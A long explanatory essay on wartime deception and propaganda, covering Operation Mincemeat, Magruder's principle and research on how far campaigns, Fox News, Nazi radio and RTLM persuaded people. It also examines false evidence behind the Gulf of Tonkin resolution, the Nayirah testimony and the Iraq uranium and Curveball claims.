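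Soon afterwards, in November, Congress repealed the main remaining parts of the Neutrality Acts, which had kept American merchant ships unarmed and out of war zones. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 212 votes to 194, so nine members changing sides would have defeated it. A forgery could in principle have decided a vote that close. But four days after the speech a German submarine sank the American destroyer *Reuben James*, killing about a hundred sailors, and that attack was a much stronger argument for repeal than a map nobody could inspect. The United States entered the war in December because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany then declared war.

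### Operation Mincemeat

In the spring of 1943 British and American forces in North Africa were preparing to invade Sicily. Because Sicily was such an obvious target, the Allies needed to make the Germans doubt that they would land there. British intelligence officers took the corpse of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless Welshman, dressed it as a Royal Marines officer called Major William Martin and chained a briefcase of letters to it. On 30 April a submarine released the body off Huelva in southern Spain, where the British knew of an active German agent. Spain was officially neutral, but some of its officers were friendly to Germany.

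The most important letter was from one senior British general to another. It mentioned a coming attack on Greece and said that the Allies would try to make the Germans expect an attack on Sicily instead. This gave the Germans a false explanation for the real preparations to attack Sicily that their spies would see. A second letter hinted at Sardinia with a joke about sardines. Spanish officers opened the letters, let German intelligence copy them and returned them to the British, who found signs that someone had unfolded the paper.

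German intelligence judged the letters genuine. On 12 May Hitler ordered that the defence of Sardinia and the Peloponnese, in southern Greece, take priority over everything else. The 1st Panzer Division travelled from France to Greece. Between March and July the number of German divisions rose from one to eight in Greece and from eight to eighteen across the Balkans as a whole. When the Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July, they faced two German divisions alongside a larger Italian force.

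Those movements were large, but the briefcase did not cause all of them. It was one part of a wider deception called Plan Barclay, which included an imaginary army in Egypt and double agents' reports. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, describes how the planners also faked two postponements of invasions that were never going to happen, which left the Germans unsure about the date as well as the place. Hitler would have sent some of those divisions to the Balkans without the letters, because Germany depended on the region for oil and metals, partisans were fighting the occupation, and Italy looked likely to collapse and leave its sector undefended.

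Even so, this is a stronger case than the other three. Decoded German messages let the British follow the reaction within days, and Hitler's order named the places that the letters pointed to. The letters probably affected the priority and timing of the reinforcements, and perhaps the choice of Greece over Sicily for an armoured division. Daniel and colleagues argue that planners should judge a deception by what they gain from it, because a target may believe a lie and still do nothing that helps them. Mincemeat did well on that test, although nobody can say how many Allied lives it saved.

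### Why it is easier to confirm a belief

The usual explanation is that Hitler already feared an attack in the Balkans. This fits what military planners call Magruder's principle, that it is easier to maintain an opponent's existing belief than to change it. The principle is named after the Confederate general John Magruder, who in 1862 marched a small force around in view of a much larger Union army whose commander was already inclined to think himself outnumbered.

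Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, gave the principle a basis in psychology. Heuer, who worked on the same research project as Daniel and colleagues, writes that intelligence analysts receive scraps of unclear information day by day. The less clear a scrap is, the more an analyst's expectations determine how they interpret it. No single report is strong enough to overturn the existing view, and analysts rarely have time to reconsider all the reports together, so they fit each new one into what they already think.

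A deceiver who confirms what the target already believes has a large margin for error, because the target will explain away leaks and inconsistencies. Changing a belief is harder, because the target may overlook or misread the clues meant to change it. Heuer cites a British attempt to expose one of the German agents whom Britain had secretly turned, in order to make other turned agents look more reliable. The Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides, however blatantly he misbehaved on British instructions.

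Heuer describes two other habits that fit Mincemeat. People find it hard to reason with evidence that is only probably reliable, so they tend to accept or reject it and then forget their doubts. An analyst who thinks a letter is 80% likely to be genuine may then plan as if it certainly were. People also tend to keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. In one experiment, researchers asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them scores unrelated to their answers. Even after the researchers admitted this, participants given high scores rated their own ability higher than those given low scores did. Similarly, Hitler kept worrying about Greece after the Allies had landed in Sicily, and in late July he sent Field Marshal Rommel to take command in Greece.

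Other deceptions of the war also reinforced what their targets already believed. Before Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, Stalin expected Hitler to issue an ultimatum first, and German deception encouraged that belief. In 1944 the Germans expected the main invasion of France near Calais, and the Allies simulated an army in south-east England to reinforce that expectation. Daniel and colleagues note that strong German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after the Normandy landings. Forged papers about Iraqi uranium purchases, which surfaced before the 2003 war, also matched what American officials already suspected.

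### Whether the record leaves out failures

Examples like these can be chosen to fit a conclusion, so researchers also counted cases. The American researcher Barton Whaley spent years compiling cases of military surprise and deception from 1914 onwards, and in 1982 he and Ronald Sherwin published an analysis of 93 strategic deceptions. Heuer concluded from the historical evidence available in 1981 that deceptions which exploit a target's existing beliefs "seldom fail". Daniel and colleagues say that deceptions almost always give the deceiver some advantage.

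Those success rates are probably too high. A deception that fooled nobody often leaves little trace, because the target never reacted and the planners had no reason to publicize it. Suppose armies attempt 200 deceptions and 120 work. If historians hear of 75% of the successes but only 15% of the failures, they will count 90 successes and 12 failures, which makes the success rate look like 88% instead of 60%. Heuer mentions a related distortion, that people remember famous deceptions more easily than comparable operations without deception.

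Some deceptions failed. In the summer of 1943, a few months after Mincemeat, the Allies pretended to prepare an invasion of France in Operation Cockade. They hoped to hold German divisions in the west and draw the German air force into battle. German commanders did not think an invasion likely that year and kept moving divisions out of France. Magruder's principle predicts this contrast with Mincemeat, but one pair of operations is weak evidence.

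Secrecy also keeps successes off the list, because a trick goes unrecorded if the target never discovered it and the deceiver never admitted to it. Daniel and colleagues point out that governments seldom admit to deception even long after a war, and that Britain and the United States had only recently opened their Second World War files. Missing failures are probably the larger problem, because victors like to tell stories of having fooled the enemy.

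Missing cases affect the principle less than the success rate, because the principle compares two kinds of deception, and that comparison would be fair if failures went missing equally often from both. Deciding what the target believed beforehand is a harder problem. Historians usually work that out after the event, and when a deception has worked, it is tempting to conclude that the victim was ready to believe it. The evidence for Hitler's fear of an attack in the Balkans does not depend on hindsight, because he had been acting on that fear before the body reached Spain.

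## How much propaganda and campaigning were found to persuade, 1940 to 2020

In the 1920s, readers learned that officials had encouraged stories such as the corpse factory, and many concluded that propaganda could make people believe almost anything. In *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell ranked it among the most powerful instruments of the modern world. Hitler praised British war propaganda in *Mein Kampf*. Both judged propaganda by how much governments had produced and who had won the war, and nobody had compared people who saw the propaganda with people who did not.

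### The first tests

For *The People's Choice* (1944), Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet tried to observe persuasion as it happened. Their interviewers questioned the same 600 or so residents of Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November 1940, while Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term against Wendell Willkie. This revealed changes that ordinary polls can miss, because those polls question different people each time and voters who swap sides can cancel each other out. About half of the residents interviewed already knew in May how they would vote, and only about 8% moved from one candidate to the other. Residents also tended to read and hear more from the side they already favoured.

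The study had no comparison group, because everyone in the county lived through the campaign. If Republican speeches kept wavering Republicans loyal, the interviews would have recorded no change, even though the speeches had worked.

During the Second World War, the US Army wanted to know whether its *Why We Fight* films, made under the Hollywood director Frank Capra, motivated recruits. A team led by the psychologist Carl Hovland, who worked for the Army, showed *The Battle of Britain* to some units but not to others, then gave all of them an anonymous questionnaire. The men who saw the film knew far more about the air battle, and some thought better of the British war effort, but they were hardly more willing to fight.

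Nine weeks after Hovland's team showed men a propaganda film, the men had forgotten many of the facts, but on some questions their opinions had moved further than in the first few days. Hovland suspected that they remembered the idea but forgot where it came from, so they stopped discounting it. He called this the sleeper effect. Later researchers found it only under narrow conditions. Where it does occur, a fake from a dubious source could become more convincing as people forget who supplied it.

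Joseph Klapper reviewed two decades of such work in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) and concluded that the media mostly reinforce what people already think, because audiences choose and remember what suits them and take their cues from friends and family. This became known as the minimal-effects view. Klapper allowed exceptions, including new subjects on which people have no opinion yet. Fabricated evidence could fall under that exception, since nobody has an opinion about an invented event beforehand, but people usually have one about the politician or country that the evidence accuses.

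### Experiments on real campaigns

By the 2000s most political scientists had rejected the minimal-effects view. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, argue that the case against it relied on weak comparisons, primary elections, and surveys taken long before anyone voted. They pooled 40 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted some voters and not others through mail, phone calls, visits or advertising.

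Kalla and Broockman estimate that contact in the last two months before a general election raised support for the sender's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Their best guess is that campaign contact persuades about 1 voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they think the evidence allows is 1 in 175.

They then ran nine new studies, seven of them randomised, with Working America, a group that sends canvassers to voters' homes. Working America first invited voters by post to take online surveys on dozens of topics, so that they would not connect the questions with the canvassers. Canvassers then visited them and delivered either a political message or an unrelated one, and a later survey asked both groups how they would vote. The average effect was again zero, and this could not be because people ignored the message, since each voter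 had talked with a canvasser on the doorstep.

An old objection to the finding that campaigns have minimal effects is that rival campaigns persuade voters equally well and cancel each other out. These experiments largely avoid that problem because an opponent who doesn't know which voters received a message cannot direct a reply at only those voters.

The effects were larger when the ballot did not tell voters which side their party was on. In ballot measures on policy questions, campaign contact moved the vote by an average of 3.2 points. In primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, the average was 4.5 points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so the evidence is weaker than Kalla and Broockman suggest.

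Campaign contact long before a general election also seemed to persuade voters when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded. In one of the pooled experiments, television advertisements early in a campaign raised support for their sponsor by about 5 points, but researchers found no remaining gain in a later survey.

Kalla and Broockman think that, close to a general election, voters have already heard the arguments they care about and otherwise decide mostly by party label. Campaigns persuaded more voters when an opponent held an unusually unpopular position and they had put great effort into finding voters who did not know about it. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* reports that in one state Working America used early experiments to find persuadable voters and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by targeting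 on polls and intuition.

These results apply only partly to fabricated evidence. The Zinoviev letter appeared four days before a general election between familiar parties, when ordinary messages persuade least. But a forgery can seem to reveal something new about a politician, as information about an unpopular position does, whereas ordinary messages repeat what voters have already heard. Kalla and Broockman did not study scandals or news coverage, and they say campaigns may matter through both.

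### One advertisement at a time

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested whether small averages hide large effects on particular people. Almost every week from March to November 2016, they randomly assigned Americans to watch either one or two current presidential campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. The 59 experiments covered 49 campaign advertisements and 34,000 people. Watching a campaign advertisement moved the target candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

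They found that the effects of advertisements varied little. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and advertisements from outside groups worked about as well as the candidates' own. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans did not respond more to pro-Republican ones. Advertisements moved ratings slightly more during the general election than during the primaries, though the difference could be chance. This timing result fits poorly with Kalla and Broockman's theory.

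Coppock and colleagues also show that a journal printing only their statistically significant estimates would have misled readers by publishing a handful of large effects, some of them in the wrong direction, and omitting dozens of small ones. Theorists might then have invented reasons why those few advertisements were special. Even the largest estimate in the intended direction was 0.43 on the five-point scale, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects eight printed numbers but leaves the conclusions unchanged.

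Most of these answers came minutes after viewing, so the experiments measured neither how long the effect lasted nor actual votes. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured votes in a field experiment with online advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times. The effect on the Democratic vote share in the targeted precincts was also small.

### Fox News and the 2000 election

Studies of whole channels have found larger effects. The conservative Fox News Channel began broadcasting in October 1996, and by November 2000 local cable companies carried it in about a fifth of American towns. Neighbouring towns often got it in different years because their cable companies had made different deals. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used these differences in timing to compare 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose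 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it.

Towns that had Fox News in 2000 had not moved towards the Republicans any faster than other towns between 1988 and 1996, before the channel existed. This suggests that the channel did not simply go to towns that were already becoming more conservative. An earlier draft of the study had found no effect, so the result depends somewhat on the data and method. Using new data, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found an effect of about the same size in 2000 and a larger one by 2008, as the channel's audience grew and its coverage moved further right.

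The shift of 0.4 to 0.7 points in towns with Fox News is no larger than the estimate for a single advertisement in 2016, but most people in those towns did not watch the channel. Its arrival raised the share who remembered watching in the past week by about 9 to 13 points, so DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate a persuasion rate of 3% to 8%. The rate rises to 12% to 28% if they count only people whose viewing diaries show at least one full half hour of Fox News in a week, because the same votes are then divided among fewer viewers. Part of the gain came from conservatives who would otherwise not have voted.

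DellaVigna and Kaplan also calculated a persuasion rate for a field experiment in which other researchers gave randomly chosen households a free subscription to the *Washington Post* before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia. The Democratic share among these households rose enough to imply a rate of 11%. Households given the conservative *Washington Times* also moved towards the Democrats, but that shift could be chance, so it is unclear how much the newspapers' slant mattered.

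### Radio and speeches in Germany

In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, said the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Some historians agree, while others think he exaggerated the importance of his own work. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) tested the claim in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, using two abrupt changes in what German stations broadcast.

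Until 1929 German radio was almost free of politics. Then the government began to broadcast its own views and kept the Nazis and the Communists almost entirely off the air. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he took over the stations. Before that day, Nazi politicians had appeared on radio four times in ten years. In the five weeks before the March 1933 election, they appeared 28 times, and 16 of those were speeches by Hitler.

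Adena and colleagues used the location and power of each transmitter to estimate how well people in more than 900 districts could receive radio broadcasts. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won about 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%. They also estimate that radio had the opposite effect in March 1933, when it added 2.9 percentage points to the Nazi vote. The party won 43.9% in that election, and radio accounted for about a quarter of its gain since November 1932.

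Transmitters mostly stood near cities, where people voted differently anyway. Adena and colleagues adjusted for this and found that good reception did not predict the Nazi vote in 1928, before the broadcasts became political. Their strongest evidence is that the effect changed direction when the broadcasts did, helping the Nazis' opponents until January 1933 and the Nazis afterward. An ordinary difference between cities and villages would not have reversed in this way. But that winter the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings, and if they did so more in places with good reception, some of the 2.9 points came from intimidation.

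The persuasion rates are 36.8% for the broadcasts against extremists in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazi broadcasts in 1933, assuming four voters for each radio subscription. The second rate is lower partly because the Nazis aimed their campaign at poorer workers, few of whom owned radios. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, since they can stay at home.

One of the larger estimates by Adena and colleagues, that radio accounted for 58% of new Nazi Party memberships in the first months of 1933, is hard to believe. People had many other reasons to join a party that had just taken control of the state, and the estimate relies on a comparison with a hypothetical Germany that had no radio at all.

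Peter Selb and Simon Munzert found much weaker effects for Hitler's public speeches. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (2018) compares voting in areas that Hitler visited between 1927 and 1933 with voting in similar areas that he did not visit. The speeches made almost no difference, except in the second round of the 1932 presidential election, when the campaign was unusually short, intense and one-sided. Newspapers also reported the speeches in places Hitler did not visit, so the comparison may miss some of their effect. Rallies also probably drew mostly existing supporters, which left fewer people to persuade than radio, which reached people who had tuned in for a concert.

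### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the murder of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) urged its listeners to take part. According to The Journalist's Resource, UN secretary-general Kofi Annan said in 2004 that hate media had been instrumental in preparing the genocide.

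Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much the radio station RTLM contributed to the Rwandan genocide by comparing villages that could receive its signal with villages where hills blocked it. More people took part in the killing in villages with reception. The paper attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the station. RTLM caused more militia violence through its influence on neighbouring villages than in the villages with reception.

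Critics object that a map of reception shows who could have heard RTLM, not who listened. Few rural Rwandans owned a radio, and many heard broadcasts in bars or at a neighbour's house. If listening was only loosely related to reception, something else about the villages might explain the pattern, such as how easily militias could reach them. Settling this requires detailed knowledge of how Rwandans used radio.

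The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators and found that most had joined because officials or neighbours recruited them in person. Prisoners have reason to say that others pressed them into it, but Straus's findings are compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's, which attribute 90% of the violence to causes other than radio. Some of the neighbours who recruited the killers may also have listened to the broadcasts.

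Even if the 10% figure is right, it does not measure how many people the radio station RTLM convinced of anything. Its broadcasts also told Hutus that the authorities wanted the killing and would not punish it, which could have led people who already hated Tutsis to take part.

In March 1992 the state station, Radio Rwanda, repeatedly read out a fabricated communiqué, supposedly from a human rights group in Nairobi, that warned of Tutsi plans to kill prominent Hutus. Hutus in the Bugesera region then killed hundreds of Tutsis, as Alison Des Forges describes in *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999). Soldiers helped lead the attacks, which suggests planning, so the communiqué probably served partly as a pretext. Nobody can say how many of the civilians who joined in would have done so without the broadcasts.

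### Why some messages persuade more than others

| What people saw or heard | Change in the vote | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact close to a US general election | 0.13 points | about 0.3% |
| One presidential advertisement, 2016 | 0.7 points | about 1.4% |
| Fox News on local cable, 1996 to 2000 | 0.4 to 0.7 points | 3% to 8%, or 12% to 28% by diary |
| Anti-extremist radio, Germany, 1930 | 4.1 points | 36.8% |
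| Nazi radio, Germany, 1933 | 2.9 points | 9.8% |

The first two persuasion rates assume that half of the voters already supported the sender's candidate, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

In 1948 Lazarsfeld and the sociologist Robert Merton argued that propaganda works best when nobody can answer it, when it builds on attitudes people already hold, and when personal contact reinforces it. Later studies mostly fit this argument. The German government kept the Nazis off the radio, and the Nazis, once in power, kept everyone off it except themselves and their coalition partner. The Fox News effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. Hitler's speeches helped the Nazis only in the most one-sided campaign.

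Rivals' freedom to reply is not the whole explanation, since campaigns also compete fiercely over ballot measures and primaries, where contact persuaded more people. Voters in those contests have no party label to rely on, whereas in a general election a Democrat who hears a charge against a Democratic candidate already has a reason to dismiss it.

Antisemitic broadcasts are the clearest case of propaganda whose effect depended on existing attitudes. In the late 1930s, towns with better reception sent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and saw more deportations of Jews, which often began with a neighbour's denunciation. Adena and colleagues found the strongest effect in towns with a long history of antisemitism. In towns where Jews had lived during the Black Death without suffering a pogrom, the broadcasts had the opposite effect. Medieval pogroms are a remote measure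 of opinion in the 1930s, but the effect was also stronger where extreme nationalists had done well in the 1924 election. This resembles Magruder's principle, that a deceiver does best by confirming what the target already believes.

The research methods probably account for some of the gap too. An experiment on individuals measures only the effect on the person who received the message. A comparison of towns also picks up the effect of what viewers told their neighbours, but hidden differences between the towns are more likely to bias it. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a finding of no effect from old voting records than one from a large planned experiment.

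### Close votes and repeated messages

An average effect near zero can still decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. If a campaign had reached half of those voters and persuaded 1 in 800 of them, it would have gained 3,750 votes, about seven times the margin. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News moved about 200,000 votes nationwide and probably decided the election.

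But almost anything that moved a few hundred votes in Florida was decisive, including mistakes in ballot design. Few elections are so close, and a forger usually cannot predict which ones will be. Opponents can also persuade a small share of voters, and if both sides persuade 1 in 800, neither gains.

Repeated messages may shift opinion more than any single one. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that broadcast hundreds of thousands, and they point out that small effects could add up to a large one. The total depends on how quickly each effect fades. If a weekly message moved opinion by 0.1 points and nothing faded, the total after a year would be 5.2 points. If half of the accumulated effect faded every week, the total would never exceed 0.2 points.

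Experiments on campaign advertising suggest that its effects fade quickly, but the Fox News studies suggest that a constant supply of messages can maintain an effect. The Republican gain in towns with Fox News did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, although viewers had four more years to learn that the channel favoured Republicans.

German newspapers had printed stories of Polish cruelty for months before the staged raid at Gleiwitz. An experiment that showed Germans only the report of the raid would probably have found a small effect. It could not have measured the effect of the earlier stories, because the comparison group would have read them too.

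## False evidence in decisions for war and blockade, 1964 to 2017

Regular polls cover the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq, and official inquiries have released many secret files on how those wars began. Researchers can therefore compare opinion before and after a piece of false evidence appeared, and can often tell what officials had already decided when they used it. They know much less about the 2017 blockade of Qatar, because the governments that imposed it have kept their files closed.

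### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

In the summer of 1964 the US destroyer *Maddox* was intercepting radio and radar signals off North Vietnam, while South Vietnamese commandos carried out American-planned raids on the same coast. On 2 August North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*, but President Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Johnson there was "no question" the raids had triggered the attack.

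On 4 August 1964 an American listening post in Vietnam intercepted part of an order telling three North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations", and warned that they might be about to attack. The Vietnamese phrase can also mean a voyage, and a US Navy station in the Philippines thought the message was about refuelling. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Hanyok's history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), shows that the boats spent the night trying to salvage two vessels damaged on 2 August.

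The warning reached the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, before dark. That night their radar operators saw contacts that appeared for a few sweeps and then vanished. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds, and sonar operators reported over two dozen torpedoes. Nearly all of these reports came from the noise of the ships' own propellers, reflected off their rudders in sharp turns. Pilots overhead saw no boats. Soon after the shooting stopped, Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, reported that the action left "many doubts".

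Johnson approved air strikes on North Vietnam by 2 p.m. in Washington. At 2.33 p.m. the NSA issued its translation of another intercepted message, which seemed to be a North Vietnamese report on that night's battle and the loss of two boats. McNamara and the military chiefs met just before 5 p.m. to decide whether the attack had really happened. They listed five pieces of evidence, two of which came from this translation. Hanyok concludes that NSA analysts had combined two unrelated messages. The translation came too late to explain Johnson's order, but it gave officials a reason to set their doubts aside before the planes took off.

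The Gulf of Tonkin evidence was misread rather than fabricated. But Hanyok also found that NSA staff left nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts out of their later summaries and added fragments taken out of context, to support the Navy's claim of an attack. Louis Giles, an NSA official, rejects that charge in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He agrees that no attack took place, but holds that the agency gave its intercepts to the rest of the government and passed on its doubts, even about single words. He also quotes McNamara's 1968 testimony that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor". According to HistoryNet, McNamara believed in the second attack until 1999.

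Congress heard none of the doubts. Johnson asked it for a resolution allowing him to take "all necessary measures" in South-East Asia. The administration had drafted the text months before (Senate Historical Office, *Chairman J. William Fulbright and the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution*, 2023). Two Senate committees questioned officials for little more than an hour and a half. Senator Wayne Morse, whom a Pentagon officer had tipped off, asked whether secret raids might have provoked North Vietnam, and McNamara said no. On 7 August the Senate passed the resolution by 88 votes to 2, after the House had approved it unanimously.

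The public was almost as united, with 85% supporting Johnson's response. The change in opinion is harder to establish. A historian told The World (2017) that Johnson's approval rose "30 percent overnight", but about three in four Americans already approved of his performance as president, so the figure must refer to something narrower, probably his handling of Vietnam. His standing in the election campaign moved much less. A Gallup poll reported in Time that autumn put him at 64%, six points higher than during the Republican convention in July, and the Democratic convention held in between may explain some of that rise.

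On 18 September 1964 American ships reported another attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, on evidence much like that of 4 August, but Johnson did not retaliate. By then Congress had passed the resolution he wanted, and he had shown voters that he could be as tough as his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater. A doubtful report was therefore enough to trigger air strikes only when they were politically useful. But the 4 August report probably did cause the strikes of 5 August, because Johnson had not retaliated for the real attack of 2 August. It also gave him an opportunity to present a resolution he already had in mind.

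The false report is a much weaker explanation for the war itself. Johnson began sustained bombing and sent combat troops in early 1965, after real attacks on American bases. He relied on the resolution as his authority, and without the August crisis Congress would probably have debated it for more than a day. It had spent 13 days on a similar request from President Eisenhower in 1957.

### The incubator testimony, 1990

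Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. On 10 October a fifteen-year-old who gave only her first name, Nayirah, told a group of members of Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them to die. The story was false. In January 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States.

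The public relations firm Hill and Knowlton arranged Nayirah's appearance as part of a $10 million campaign for Citizens for a Free Kuwait, a front for Kuwait's ruling family. MERIP, a research group that publishes a magazine on the Middle East, reported that the firm tested horror stories on focus groups, found that the incubator story worked best, coached Nayirah and sent a video of her testimony to the media. Hill and Knowlton denied wrongdoing and asked a German court to make a television programme retract its report on the affair, but the court refused.

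President George H. W. Bush repeated the incubator story many times. In December the human rights organisation Amnesty International repeated it too, reporting more than 300 dead babies. People with good reason to distrust the Kuwaiti government therefore heard the story from an organisation with no stake in it. Amnesty withdrew the claim after the war.

Despite this, public opinion hardly moved. In November, 46% of Americans wanted to keep relying on economic sanctions and 42% wanted to go to war. In early January the figures were 43% and 45%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Both polls came after the testimony, so any immediate effect would already be in the November figure. Allen, O'Loughlin and colleagues (1994), in *The Media and the Gulf War*, provide the nearest thing to an earlier reading by combining three differently worded questions into one measure of support for using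 force. The measure starts on 30 August, six weeks before Nayirah spoke, and fluctuates without a lasting rise until mid-January, when it stood at 50%.

The polling series rules out a large, lasting effect, but not a small one. It has only two points a month, and Allen and colleagues carried the previous figure forward where no poll existed. It also can't show whether support would have fallen without the story. The country stayed evenly split even though conditions favoured persuasion. From August to early January, the American networks' evening news programmes gave opposition to the military build-up only 29 minutes, about 1% of their coverage of the crisis.

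The split ended when the bombing began on 16 January 1991. Support in the combined series rose from 50% to 72% by the end of the month and reached 80% during the ground offensive in February. The political scientist John Mueller calls this a rally around the flag, the rise in support that presidents usually gain in a sudden international crisis. According to the University of Rochester's summary of his book on the war, Mueller thinks Bush led the country into it by persuading people that it was inevitable, not that it was right or wise.

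The incubator story had a better chance of affecting the outcome in the Senate, which authorised the war on 12 January by 52 votes to 47. Several senators repeated the story in the debate, and the resolution would have failed if three supporters had voted against it. But senators who cited the story may have made up their minds for other reasons. To show that the testimony decided the vote, historians would have to identify at least three undecided senators whom it won over, and nobody has done so. By the time of the vote, Bush had about half a million troops in the Gulf, and the United Nations had set a deadline for Iraq to withdraw. He later wrote that he would have ordered the attack even if Congress had voted no.

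### The Niger papers and Curveball, 2001 to 2003

The case for invading Iraq in 2003 included forged documents about a uranium sale and the invented testimony of an Iraqi refugee.

In October 2001 Italian military intelligence told the CIA that Niger, in West Africa, had agreed to sell Iraq several tons of uranium. A second Italian report in February 2002 included what looked like the text of the agreement. Both reports were based on forged papers, but the CIA had only the reports. The American military's intelligence agency wrote its own summary, which gave the amount as 500 tons. Vice President Dick Cheney read it and asked the CIA for its view, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The CIA sent a retired ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. He reported that a sale was very unlikely, because foreign companies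 under international inspection controlled the uranium mines.

Over the next year, State Department analysts repeatedly warned that the claim was not credible, and CIA officials got it removed from a speech President George W. Bush gave in October 2002. Yet it appeared in that month's National Intelligence Estimate, the joint assessment of the American intelligence agencies. On 28 January 2003 Bush told Congress that Britain had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. Eight days later Secretary of State Colin Powell left the claim out of his speech to the UN Security Council.

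The second fabrication came from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer seeking asylum in Germany, whom intelligence officers codenamed Curveball. He told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories that made biological weapons. The Germans passed on his reports but would not let the CIA question him. His story became the main basis for the American claim that Iraq had such laboratories. Powell presented that claim to the Security Council with drawings of the trucks. In 2011 Janabi admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made the story up because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

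Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, counts Curveball among the defectors supplied by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group campaigning for an invasion. A 2005 presidential commission found no connection between him and the group. The group did supply a different defector who seemed to confirm the story of the trucks. The Pentagon's intelligence agency labelled that man a fabricator in May 2002, but his account still appeared in the October estimate and Powell's speech.

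### Why the forgeries passed

The Niger papers were crude. One letter, dated 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors were then working in Iraq, received the information from the United States on 4 February 2003 and had identified the papers as forgeries by 3 March.

American analysts did not catch the mistakes in 2002 mainly because they did not have the documents. They had only a summary from a friendly intelligence service that vouched for its source, so they had no letterhead or signature to check. An Italian journalist gave copies to the US embassy in Rome only on 9 October 2002, two days before Congress finished voting to authorise war. State Department analysts then sent the papers to other agencies with a warning that they were probably fake. But the CIA's weapons analysts did not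 learn until mid-January 2003 that other agencies had the documents, although the embassy had given the CIA its own set. Kerr (2004) reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the Senate Intelligence Committee blamed the CIA for this delay.

The same forgery reached Washington by more than one route. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium and believed it. In March 2003 the Americans learned that France had been relying on the forged papers.

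Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance of a uranium deal and receives a report that is four times as likely to appear if the deal is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the analyst should now put the chance at 50%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 80%. But if both reports come from the same papers, the second adds nothing, and the chance stays at 50%. Britain has always said that its claim rested on separate intelligence, which it has never published.

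The analysts' expectations also made the false evidence easier to accept. After the 1991 war, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than anyone had suspected, and American agencies did not want to underestimate it again. The Senate committee described a "collective presumption" that Iraq had banned weapons. Prados notes that Iraq's foreign minister, whom the CIA had recruited, and several Iraqi scientists told the agency that Iraq had none. They were right, but American intelligence largely discounted their accounts while using exiles' claims that it had reason to doubt. Magruder's principle applied here even without a skilled deceiver, because the forger and Curveball only had to supply what their audience expected.

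### Had Washington already decided?

The CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons in October 2002 that was supposedly a shortened version of the intelligence estimate. Prados found a draft from July, two months before Congress asked for the estimate, and the later changes had only strengthened the charges. Cheney told an audience in August, also before the estimate existed, that Iraq had resumed trying to get nuclear weapons. The head of British intelligence had returned from Washington in July with the impression that war had become inevitable.

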